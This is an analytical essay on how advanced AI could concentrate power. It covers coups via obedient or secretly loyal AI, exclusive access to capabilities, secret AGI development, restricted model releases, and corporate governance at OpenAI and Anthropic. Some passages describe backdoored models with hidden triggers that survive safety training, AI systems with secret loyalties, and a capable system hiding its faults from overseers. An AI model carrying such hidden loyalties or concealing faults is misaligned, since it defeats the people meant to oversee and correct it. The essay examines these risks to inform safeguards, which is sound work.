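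Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a check on rulers' power by letting them act without other people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or carry it out slowly. A ruler whose AI systems did all of this work would not need to persuade anyone. They think the people best placed to exploit this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

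### AI systems that obey a few leaders

Human loyalty has limits, but developers could train an AI system to follow one person's instructions whatever they were. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because many people would object, especially where armies are involved, but it does expect leaders to press for obedience, often for ordinary reasons. A manager may say that extra ethical constraints slow down the work. A president can point out that he lawfully commands the armed forces, and in a war few people would have time to argue.

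Vague rules could have the same result. Suppose developers train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. People might not find out which one the system puts first until the two conflict.

As its main safeguard, Forethought proposes that the documents developers use to shape a model's behaviour require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Governments should also divide control over military systems among several officials, so that no single person commands enough of them to overthrow the state. Independent groups should test the systems in a wide range of situations before anyone relies on them.

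Someone still has to decide what the law means when officials disagree. Developers could train AI systems to accept a committee's rulings, much as people accept a court's, but Forethought warns that the committee could then seize power itself. Judges can't do this today because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to run the country. Forethought has no full solution, but it recommends a very large effort to find cases in which the rules would fail.

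### Hidden loyalties

Developers might also build a system that appears to serve the public while secretly working for somebody else. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an early hint that this is possible. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until they met a particular trigger, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers planted that behaviour deliberately and were not studying loyalty, so the result is not evidence that anyone has put secret loyalties in a real product.

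Forethought thinks that, for now, hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would take so much technical work that colleagues would notice. That protection would weaken if AI systems took over building their successors, because few human employees might then see what the company's leaders had asked for.

Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also wants companies to divide development among separate teams and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. These controls should apply to the most senior executives too. Governments should buy from several developers, so that one company's systems can monitor another's.

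Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty if the company's technology is far ahead of theirs. Audits can also shift power from one group to another without reducing it, as Hadshar explained to Zershaaneh Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them, and an audit that exposed this would remove a check on the government. The Pentagon once claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, though it backed away from the claim in court. A secret switch could prevent an abuse or wreck a lawful mission, and the company alone would judge whether the government was misusing its systems.

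### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that one group can use powerful AI capabilities that others lack. Unlike the loyalty problems, it could be dangerous even if governments and armies had hardly adopted AI.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect that fewer people will have access to the most capable AI. Frontier models are becoming so expensive that fewer companies may be able to afford to build them. The first company whose AI can do most AI research might pull far ahead of the others, or a government might merge the leading projects. Access could also narrow inside a company. Researchers need the best models to do their jobs today, but if AI systems replaced those researchers, only a few executives might still have access. A chief executive could demand to use a model without the usual limits or monitoring.

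As a remedy, Forethought proposes sharing capabilities as widely as their danger allows. Tools for general planning and analysis would be public where possible. Developers would share more dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies, such as auditors, government safety institutes and legislators from more than one party. Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use, because attackers and defenders both begin by finding a flaw.

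Sharing a capability is also risky, because each additional user might misuse it or let it leak. A single national project could guard its models better, spend more on safety and end the race between companies. But outsiders would lack the expertise to inspect it, and no rival could check its power. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. But the officials who decided it was necessary might also control it.

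A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that some leaders would seize power if given an easy opportunity but would never work to create one. This is plausible, but resistance depends on the other powerful people noticing in time.

### Concentration without a plot

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without a coup. She starts by noting that economic power is still widely shared, with no company earning as much as 1% of the world's GDP.

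Much of that distribution depends on work. People can withhold their labour, and nobody can seize and hoard their ability to work. They would lose this leverage if AI could do everything of economic value. Wealth would also buy more power than it does now. Today a billionaire who wants a million workers has to find them, persuade them and get them to work together, whereas copying an AI worker takes only money and computing power.

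In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI tools from big technology companies, and the tools favour politicians who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the most generous payments, and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Michels also described party members who were grateful to leave the work to officials, but those officials still needed the members.

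Nearly everyone would lose from this, including many people who are powerful now, so they should have strong reason to prevent it. Hadshar agrees this is the strongest objection to her view. She fears that people may fail to act together, or may not notice what is happening, especially if journalists and judges come to depend on AI to keep up with events. But she also thinks AI could help large numbers of people coordinate, which would strengthen the majority.

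Her scenario may understate voters' power. Pensioners depend heavily on the state, yet politicians work hard to please them. But those politicians also need working people to pay taxes. Forethought compares a government that lived off taxes on AI companies to one that lives off oil and so has less need to keep its citizens prosperous.

### Why good intentions offer limited protection

The measures a careful group would take to prevent disaster can also give it control. Secrecy protects a dangerous model from thieves, but it also stops legislators from asking about it. Merging rival projects ends the race between them and leaves no competitor to offer an alternative. When a company restricts a model's release, it keeps the model away from criminals but also gives an advantage to the partners it chooses. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether the motive is safety or power.

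The group's own members may not be able to tell either, because their motives can change once they have power. Trotsky's warning about small bodies acting for larger ones did not depend on anyone starting with bad motives. The LessWrong defence of concentrated control depends on the eventual ruler being reasonably decent, but outsiders could not verify this beforehand or correct a mistake afterwards.

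A more useful test is whether the group accepts checks that don't undermine its safety purpose. A company that keeps a model secret to prevent theft can still show it to a few inspectors who have promised confidentiality. If it refuses, it should give the public a better explanation than "security", although the refusal would not prove that it wanted power, since every extra person could leak something.

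### Training advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, used to think that openness would make the AI race worse and that the best protection was for good people to win it. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

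He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, because they would fear public anger, faster competitors and enemies who might shut them down. They would probably tell the White House, whose support they would need if an employee exposed the project, but hardly anyone else.

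Kokotajlo's safety argument is that very few people would then be looking for mistakes. A few dozen would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Engineers can repair many faults after they appear, but a very capable system that tried to hide its faults might cause a catastrophe the first time people missed one. Kokotajlo thinks hurried development would produce at least a few faults of that kind.

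His ethical argument applies even if the system works perfectly, because a tiny group would then hold unprecedented power over everyone else. He hopes the group would give up that power but expects its members to face temptations. For instance, they might fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that rivals learn what is possible from an announcement, and that anyone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Secrecy has arguably worked before. In 1940 American physicists withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this choice delayed them, but publishing the measurements could have helped them.

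Kokotajlo draws a different lesson from the same period. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from Soviet spies, so he says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an AGI project even if the American public hears little about it, and he thinks rivals will be racing about as hard as they can anyway. His argument is less convincing for other American companies, which probably cannot spy as well as a state can and might speed up after an announcement.

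As a compromise, he proposes that companies keep a model's parameters secret but disclose its existence and abilities. Once a company's systems reached agreed scores on tests, it would publish its best internal results and its argument that the public was safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access, and employees could criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. He concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but thinks companies and governments tend to exaggerate that risk. He also says he is not confident in the details.

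Giving ten thousand researchers access would very likely lead to leaks. Forethought's smaller group of auditors, officials and legislators would be easier to protect but would have less expertise. Either approach would address most of the case for secrecy, because the strongest security argument is for protecting the model itself, and neither would share its parameters.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

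Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported. The company let selected organisations use the model through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic chose which organisations got access. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and describes more than 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gives no selection procedure. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by the vendor blog WaveSpeedAI, access was "invitation-only". An organisation that Anthropic left out could not apply, so it had no refusal to appeal against.

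The choice was defensible on security grounds, since flaws in these companies' products could expose billions of people. It also followed Forethought's advice to let defenders use cyber capabilities first. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the process "public-spirited". But two of the partners, Amazon and Google, had invested in Anthropic, so the company also had commercial reasons to include them.

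The programme's partners had asked for confidentiality terms because they feared that attackers would target them, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). But the terms limited what other organisations could learn about flaws that their own systems might also have. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that lawmakers worried such limits could weaken everyone else's defences. In May Anthropic told partners that they could generally share findings with other companies, regulators, journalists and the public, subject to the usual rules on responsible disclosure.

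By then the White House had become a second gatekeeper for Anthropic's Mythos model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Officials doubted that Anthropic had as much computing capacity as its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic denying that capacity was a constraint.

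On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It gave clearer reasons this time. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which Anthropic admitted were not well represented in the first group. Measuring harm by the number of people affected favours organisations with a very wide reach. An attack on Estonia's electricity grid could be a disaster for Estonians but would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

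Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, the company disabled both for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic no longer decided alone, but a foreign hospital that lost access had even less chance of questioning the decision.

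Organisations can now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lists what the company considers:

- the kind of work an organisation does, and whether Anthropic can confirm its identity;
- its security controls;
- the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access;
- whom the work is ultimately for, with more caution about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

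Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and reviews every applicant for the highest level of access together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to that level without new approval for current models, so organisations that Anthropic chose before it published these factors keep their access. The page explains why an applicant might fail but describes no appeal, and Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw access. Forethought wanted several parties to monitor how defenders use such capabilities, whereas the page describes monitoring by Anthropic.

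The restriction has narrowed, however. Anthropic developed its Fable models to offer similar abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and reports that they scored 75.3% and 74.6% on a test of scientific research. The restriction now applies mainly to advanced work in cybersecurity and biology, which is easier to defend than reserving a better general-purpose model for a few users.

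### OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026. It said GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level of cyber risk under OpenAI's safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had written the framework, judged the model against it and decided to restrict access.

A company in that position should at least publish how it selects testers and let an independent reviewer examine refusals. Otherwise a security firm that competes with one of the chosen testers cannot tell whether it was refused on security grounds or for commercial reasons. The reviewer could examine the reasons in private, so the company would not have to reveal anything useful to attackers.

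### Whether these scenarios are too speculative

Neither restriction gave anyone the power to take over a country. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems available then. It means AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber operations, and can control robots that replace soldiers. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Sceptics can add that coups are rare in established democracies and that armies are usually cautious about handing control to machines. Nobody can put a reliable probability on such a long chain of events.

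The objection is a strong reason to doubt confident predictions, but a weaker reason to reject precautions that impose little burden. Rules about who controls military AI are one such precaution now, and they would be harder to introduce once a leader depended on those systems. More burdensome measures, such as giving thousands of outsiders access to unreleased models, need stronger evidence.

One warning sign would be a single developer pulling far ahead of the rest. In the results Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 led OpenAI's and Google's models on most of the tests they shared, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better on business workflows. This is evidence that no developer is far ahead, at least among announced models. A growing gap between those models and the ones a company uses internally would suggest that the company is pulling ahead.

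Restricted releases can also provide evidence over time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If equally capable models become freely available and a company still reserves its own for selected partners, security will no longer explain the restriction. The signs of Hadshar's gradual version would be workers receiving a shrinking share of national income, governments relying more on taxes from AI companies, and policy staying the same whichever party wins.

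Evidence of the loyalty problems would be more specific, such as a government contract that puts one official's orders above the law, an executive's unrecorded use of a model, or a developer's refusal to show auditors its training data. Employees would often see this evidence first, so Forethought wants them to have secure ways to report it and protection from retaliation. But that safeguard would weaken as AI systems replaced employees.

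## Do charters, boards and trusts bind a company's leaders?

While they were still small, OpenAI and Anthropic gave others the right to overrule their leaders, because their founders expected commercial pressure to grow. OpenAI's board used that right in November 2023 but had to reverse its decision within days. Anthropic revised its arrangements before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and those arrangements have not yet faced an open dispute.

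### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and consider the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

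Delaware law does not say how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. A board that read a safety report and then released a risky model would probably pass this test, and so would a board that held the same model back. The law therefore gives directors permission to put safety first but hardly ever forces them to. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

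Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by a model has no claim under this law unless they own shares. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which were worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, which was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Going public therefore made it far easier to bring a case, but not to win one. Shareholders may also sue because they think the company spent too much on safety.

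A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has let shareholders approve this by an ordinary majority, unless the company's charter requires a larger one. Elon Musk's xAI dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it, and CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the business it later created to raise money. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped to design. Investors could receive profits up to a cap but could not choose the board.

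On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal authority to dismiss him, but they gave the staff and the public almost no further explanation.

Microsoft, the main investor, supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. Most employees held equity, and many were about to sell some of it in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion but might collapse without Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return. Five days after dismissing him, the board agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted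 against him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had legal authority over the organization, but other people controlled nearly everything that made it valuable. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, he might have rebuilt the laboratory inside Microsoft, where no charity would have supervised him. Wolfgang Kapp's coup government in Germany fell in 1920 because officials and workers would not cooperate with it. OpenAI's employees had the same kind of power to refuse cooperation, and they used it to protect Altman from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

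The episode was only partly the fight over safety that people often describe. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because a board cannot supervise safety without accurate information from its chief executive.

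The directors also failed to adequately explain their decision. They had put hundreds of people's jobs and savings at risk, and those people had little to judge the directors by except one vague sentence. A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors, but it would have given employees who cared about the charity's purpose a reason to side with them.

### What the attorneys general changed

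In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware and California could object to the charity giving up control of its most valuable asset. Former employees were among those who asked them to. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talking to both offices, and completed a different restructuring that October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits.

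The two attorneys general agreed not to object on conditions that included these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to halt the release of a model.
- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

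On paper this is stronger than ordinary public benefit law, because the directors may not trade safety against profit at all. A named committee also has a specific power to stop a release. But at the outset everyone on the foundation's board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was mostly supervising itself. The conditions also did not remove the pressures of 2023. Employees can still threaten to leave, and they now own shares whose value has no cap, so they have more to lose from a confrontation.

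Musk, an early donor to the charity, tried to enforce its purpose himself by suing OpenAI and Altman for abandoning it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and ruled in January 2026 that a jury should hear it. Musk runs a competing AI company, so he also had commercial reasons to sue. His claim depended on money he had given, so even a victory would not give members of the public the right to bring a similar case.

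The conditions exist because OpenAI started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same leverage over it, and it had to build its own check.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with places for five trustees who hold no shares. The trustees elect part of the board but cannot dismiss Amodei directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, they also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They exert influence mainly by choosing the directors who supervise Amodei and by giving advice.

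Anthropic picked the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

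Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's choice of directors supports his view. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know how to supervise a large organisation, but would probably depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

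Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors cannot replace them by buying shares. But no outsider can remove a trustee who has grown too close to the management, and the other trustees can decline to re-elect a difficult colleague within a year.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust gained that majority in April 2026 with Narasimhan's appointment. The business ethicist Kingston says Anthropic has "Kinda" kept the promise. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The LessWrong contributor loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October.

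The trustees could apparently have filled the seat at any time, so the founders were not shutting them out. They may have struggled to find someone without a conflict of interest. Still, the trustees' main job is to elect directors, and they left the deciding seat empty for at least four months while the company prepared to go public.

Outsiders also could not check the trust's full powers, because on 7 October its founding agreement was still private, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit whom it can appoint. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had suggested that the relevant document might clearly show that the trust had no real power. That suggestion is too strong given the trust's appointments since then. loops thought the stock market listing might make both agreements public, but argued that Anthropic should publish them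 anyway because the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable AI.

### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each and received about $91.6 billion before fees. Some existing shareholders also sold smaller holdings. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid a further $26 billion for shares without ordinary votes.

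The company now has five classes of shares, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports from the filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
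| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | No |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders decide by majority how to use it, with one vote each. While all seven remain, any four can settle an ordinary shareholder vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, for instance because one has left and the other six split evenly, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

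Together, the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options. That is roughly 9% of the company at the offering price, so their voting power is more than five times their financial stake. Anthropic defends the arrangement in the filing by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This defence is close to the argument for guardianship that Dahl rejected. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they have less to gain personally from a high share price, but other shareholders still cannot outvote them if their judgement is poor.

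Anthropic has told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, and that the founders and the trust may have interests that differ from investors' interests, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The structure could also make it harder for shareholders to remove directors or accept a takeover the leaders dislike. Investors who dislike these terms can choose not to buy shares, but people who own no shares cannot opt out of the consequences of the company's decisions.

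The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment. The special vote could therefore last about a year and a half after the number of founders falls below three, or for decades if three of them stay.

The board becomes staggered only then, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Only some of a staggered board's directors come up for election each year, so a hostile investor needs more than one annual meeting to replace most of them. The founders don't need this protection while they hold 50.1% of the vote. Once they have gone, it would slow any new shareholder who wanted to replace the directors that ordinary shareholders elect, and the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

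Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. Controlled companies can skip some of the exchange's rules about independent directors. Anthropic says it will use this exemption only for the committee that handles board nominations, so insiders can sit on that committee.

### A contested vote

The trust's majority is less solid than the table suggests. According to press accounts of the filing, the trust fills three of the board's seven seats on its own, and other shareholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. The trust also elects the seventh director, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz also notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

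Suppose Anthropic has a profitable new model. The trust's three directors want to delay its release for six months of extra testing, and the three the founders elected want to release it now, so the seventh director decides. The trust proposed this person, but the founders' committee could have rejected anyone likely to side with the trust in such a dispute. The two sides would probably have settled on a moderate whose vote neither could predict.

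Now suppose the founders and the trust never agreed on a candidate, the seat is empty, and the board splits three to three. Before the listing, the rules let Amodei break a tie, and if that rule still applies, the company releases the model. Even without it, a motion to stop the release would fail for lack of a majority, so management could go ahead. A long argument over the seat therefore hurts the founders less than it hurts the trust.

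Removing the seventh director would not help the trust much either. The trust could presumably dismiss a director who had voted with the founders, but it would need the committee's consent to appoint a replacement, and until then the board would be tied again.

A vote to dismiss Amodei might go differently. Before the listing, he could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, and he would plainly have one here. If he also had to stay out of the vote, the trust's three directors would outnumber the other two, even with the seventh seat empty. If he could vote, the motion would fail in a three-to-three tie. Lawyers would probably dispute whether he could vote, and the company's share price would probably fall in the meantime.

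Directors who win a vote to dismiss a chief executive might still see the decision overturned, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that year that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time. He was right in the sense that Anthropic's shareholders have formal rights and OpenAI's investors had none. But Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300 in September 2026, could threaten to leave with a dismissed chief executive, as OpenAI's did. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also put pressure on the board, because cloud marketplaces they run bring in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue. Google and Microsoft hold shares without ordinary votes, but Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 and still helped to overturn its decision.

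The trust has an advantage over OpenAI's old board because its trustees are not directors and can replace some of the directors without a board meeting. The trustees could strengthen their position by saying in advance what would make them intervene. Employees and investors would then have less reason to suspect that an intervention came from a personal quarrel.

### Whether shareholders can end the trust

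Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Press accounts put the figure at 85% of the vote. loops found no provision for this in the company's pre-offering charter and assumed it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The protection an 85% rule gives depends on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1% counts as it does on general matters, they would need another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or roughly 70% of the Class A votes. Ordinary investors could therefore save the trust if enough of them wanted to. Mowshowitz reads the filing differently and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

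If he is right, the final check on the founders is their own staff. Employees who have given away much of their wealth may care deeply about the mission, and they know far more about the models than a pension fund's managers do. But they work for the founders, and at OpenAI almost all the staff sided with the chief executive.

### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's appointments are its best-documented acts. It is also entitled to advance notice of certain decisions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That notice would give its directors a chance to object.

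Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly advised the company on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, and it contributed a commentary to the company's Public Benefit Report for 2026. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the report. A commentary by trustees who own no shares is therefore a modest improvement on the company assessing itself. It is harder to tell whether the trust's advice had any effect, because Anthropic might have restricted Mythos anyway. The trust would show its independence more clearly by disclosing a case in which it disagreed with management and what happened next.

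### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic has also made written promises about its conduct, separate from its legal structure. The best known was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic said it would pause training or hold back the model until they were.

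The pledge had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model under stricter security, as the policy required. But the pledge was never absolute. From 2024 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the trust, which had no power to block the change.

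A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, although the promise concerned catastrophic risks from models, not the Pentagon's contract. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious. It promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

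Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a well-resourced state. And governments had mostly not adopted the regulation Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage.

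These reasons are serious, and openly withdrawing a promise harms trust less than quietly breaking it. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when a company would lose a lot by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it stood to lose more. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR thought the change suggested that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

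Another weakness of the new condition is that it applies only if Anthropic is well ahead. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so none would have to stop even if every developer adopted the same rule. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounded closer to the old one. He said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

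In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He says it also described AI that improves itself as central to its business, and claimed it would lose to its rivals without such AI. The prospectus is consistent with Amodei's statement if he meant only that each model will get the testing it needs, but not if he meant that Anthropic would stop alone while its competitors continued.

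Anthropic's cloud computing contracts would also make a long pause expensive. It must pay around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of the agreements, even if a pause left it with less use for the computers. Amodei argues that the offering strengthens the company's resolve by improving its finances, and this is partly right. Anthropic has raised or held about $250 billion, counting its cash and short-term investments at the end of June and the money it raised in November. That could pay for a delay of months, but a delay of years would be much harder to fund, especially if customers left for newer models.

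Listing does create a new way to enforce such promises, because investors can sue a public company whose leaders knowingly mislead them, and regulators can penalise it. But to win a lawsuit over the listing-day pledge, investors would have to show that Amodei did not mean it when he made it and that breaking it cost them money. If Anthropic released a model too early and its shares went up, they would have no loss to sue over. Courts also often dismiss general statements of intent as too vague for anyone to rely on.

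## Can outsiders inspect and correct the companies?

Most people whom a dangerous model could hurt have no shareholder rights in the company that built it, so they depend on others to check on the company. Outsiders with no special access can only read what the company publishes. They can inspect its models and records if the company lets them in, and they can make it change if they have legal power.

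### What the companies publish

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a technical document about the tests it ran, the dangerous abilities and misbehaviour it found, and the safeguards it added. Many companies also publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company pays for this work and does most of it. Readers can spot gaps and contradictions, but they cannot examine the underlying records or repeat a test on a model the company keeps to itself.

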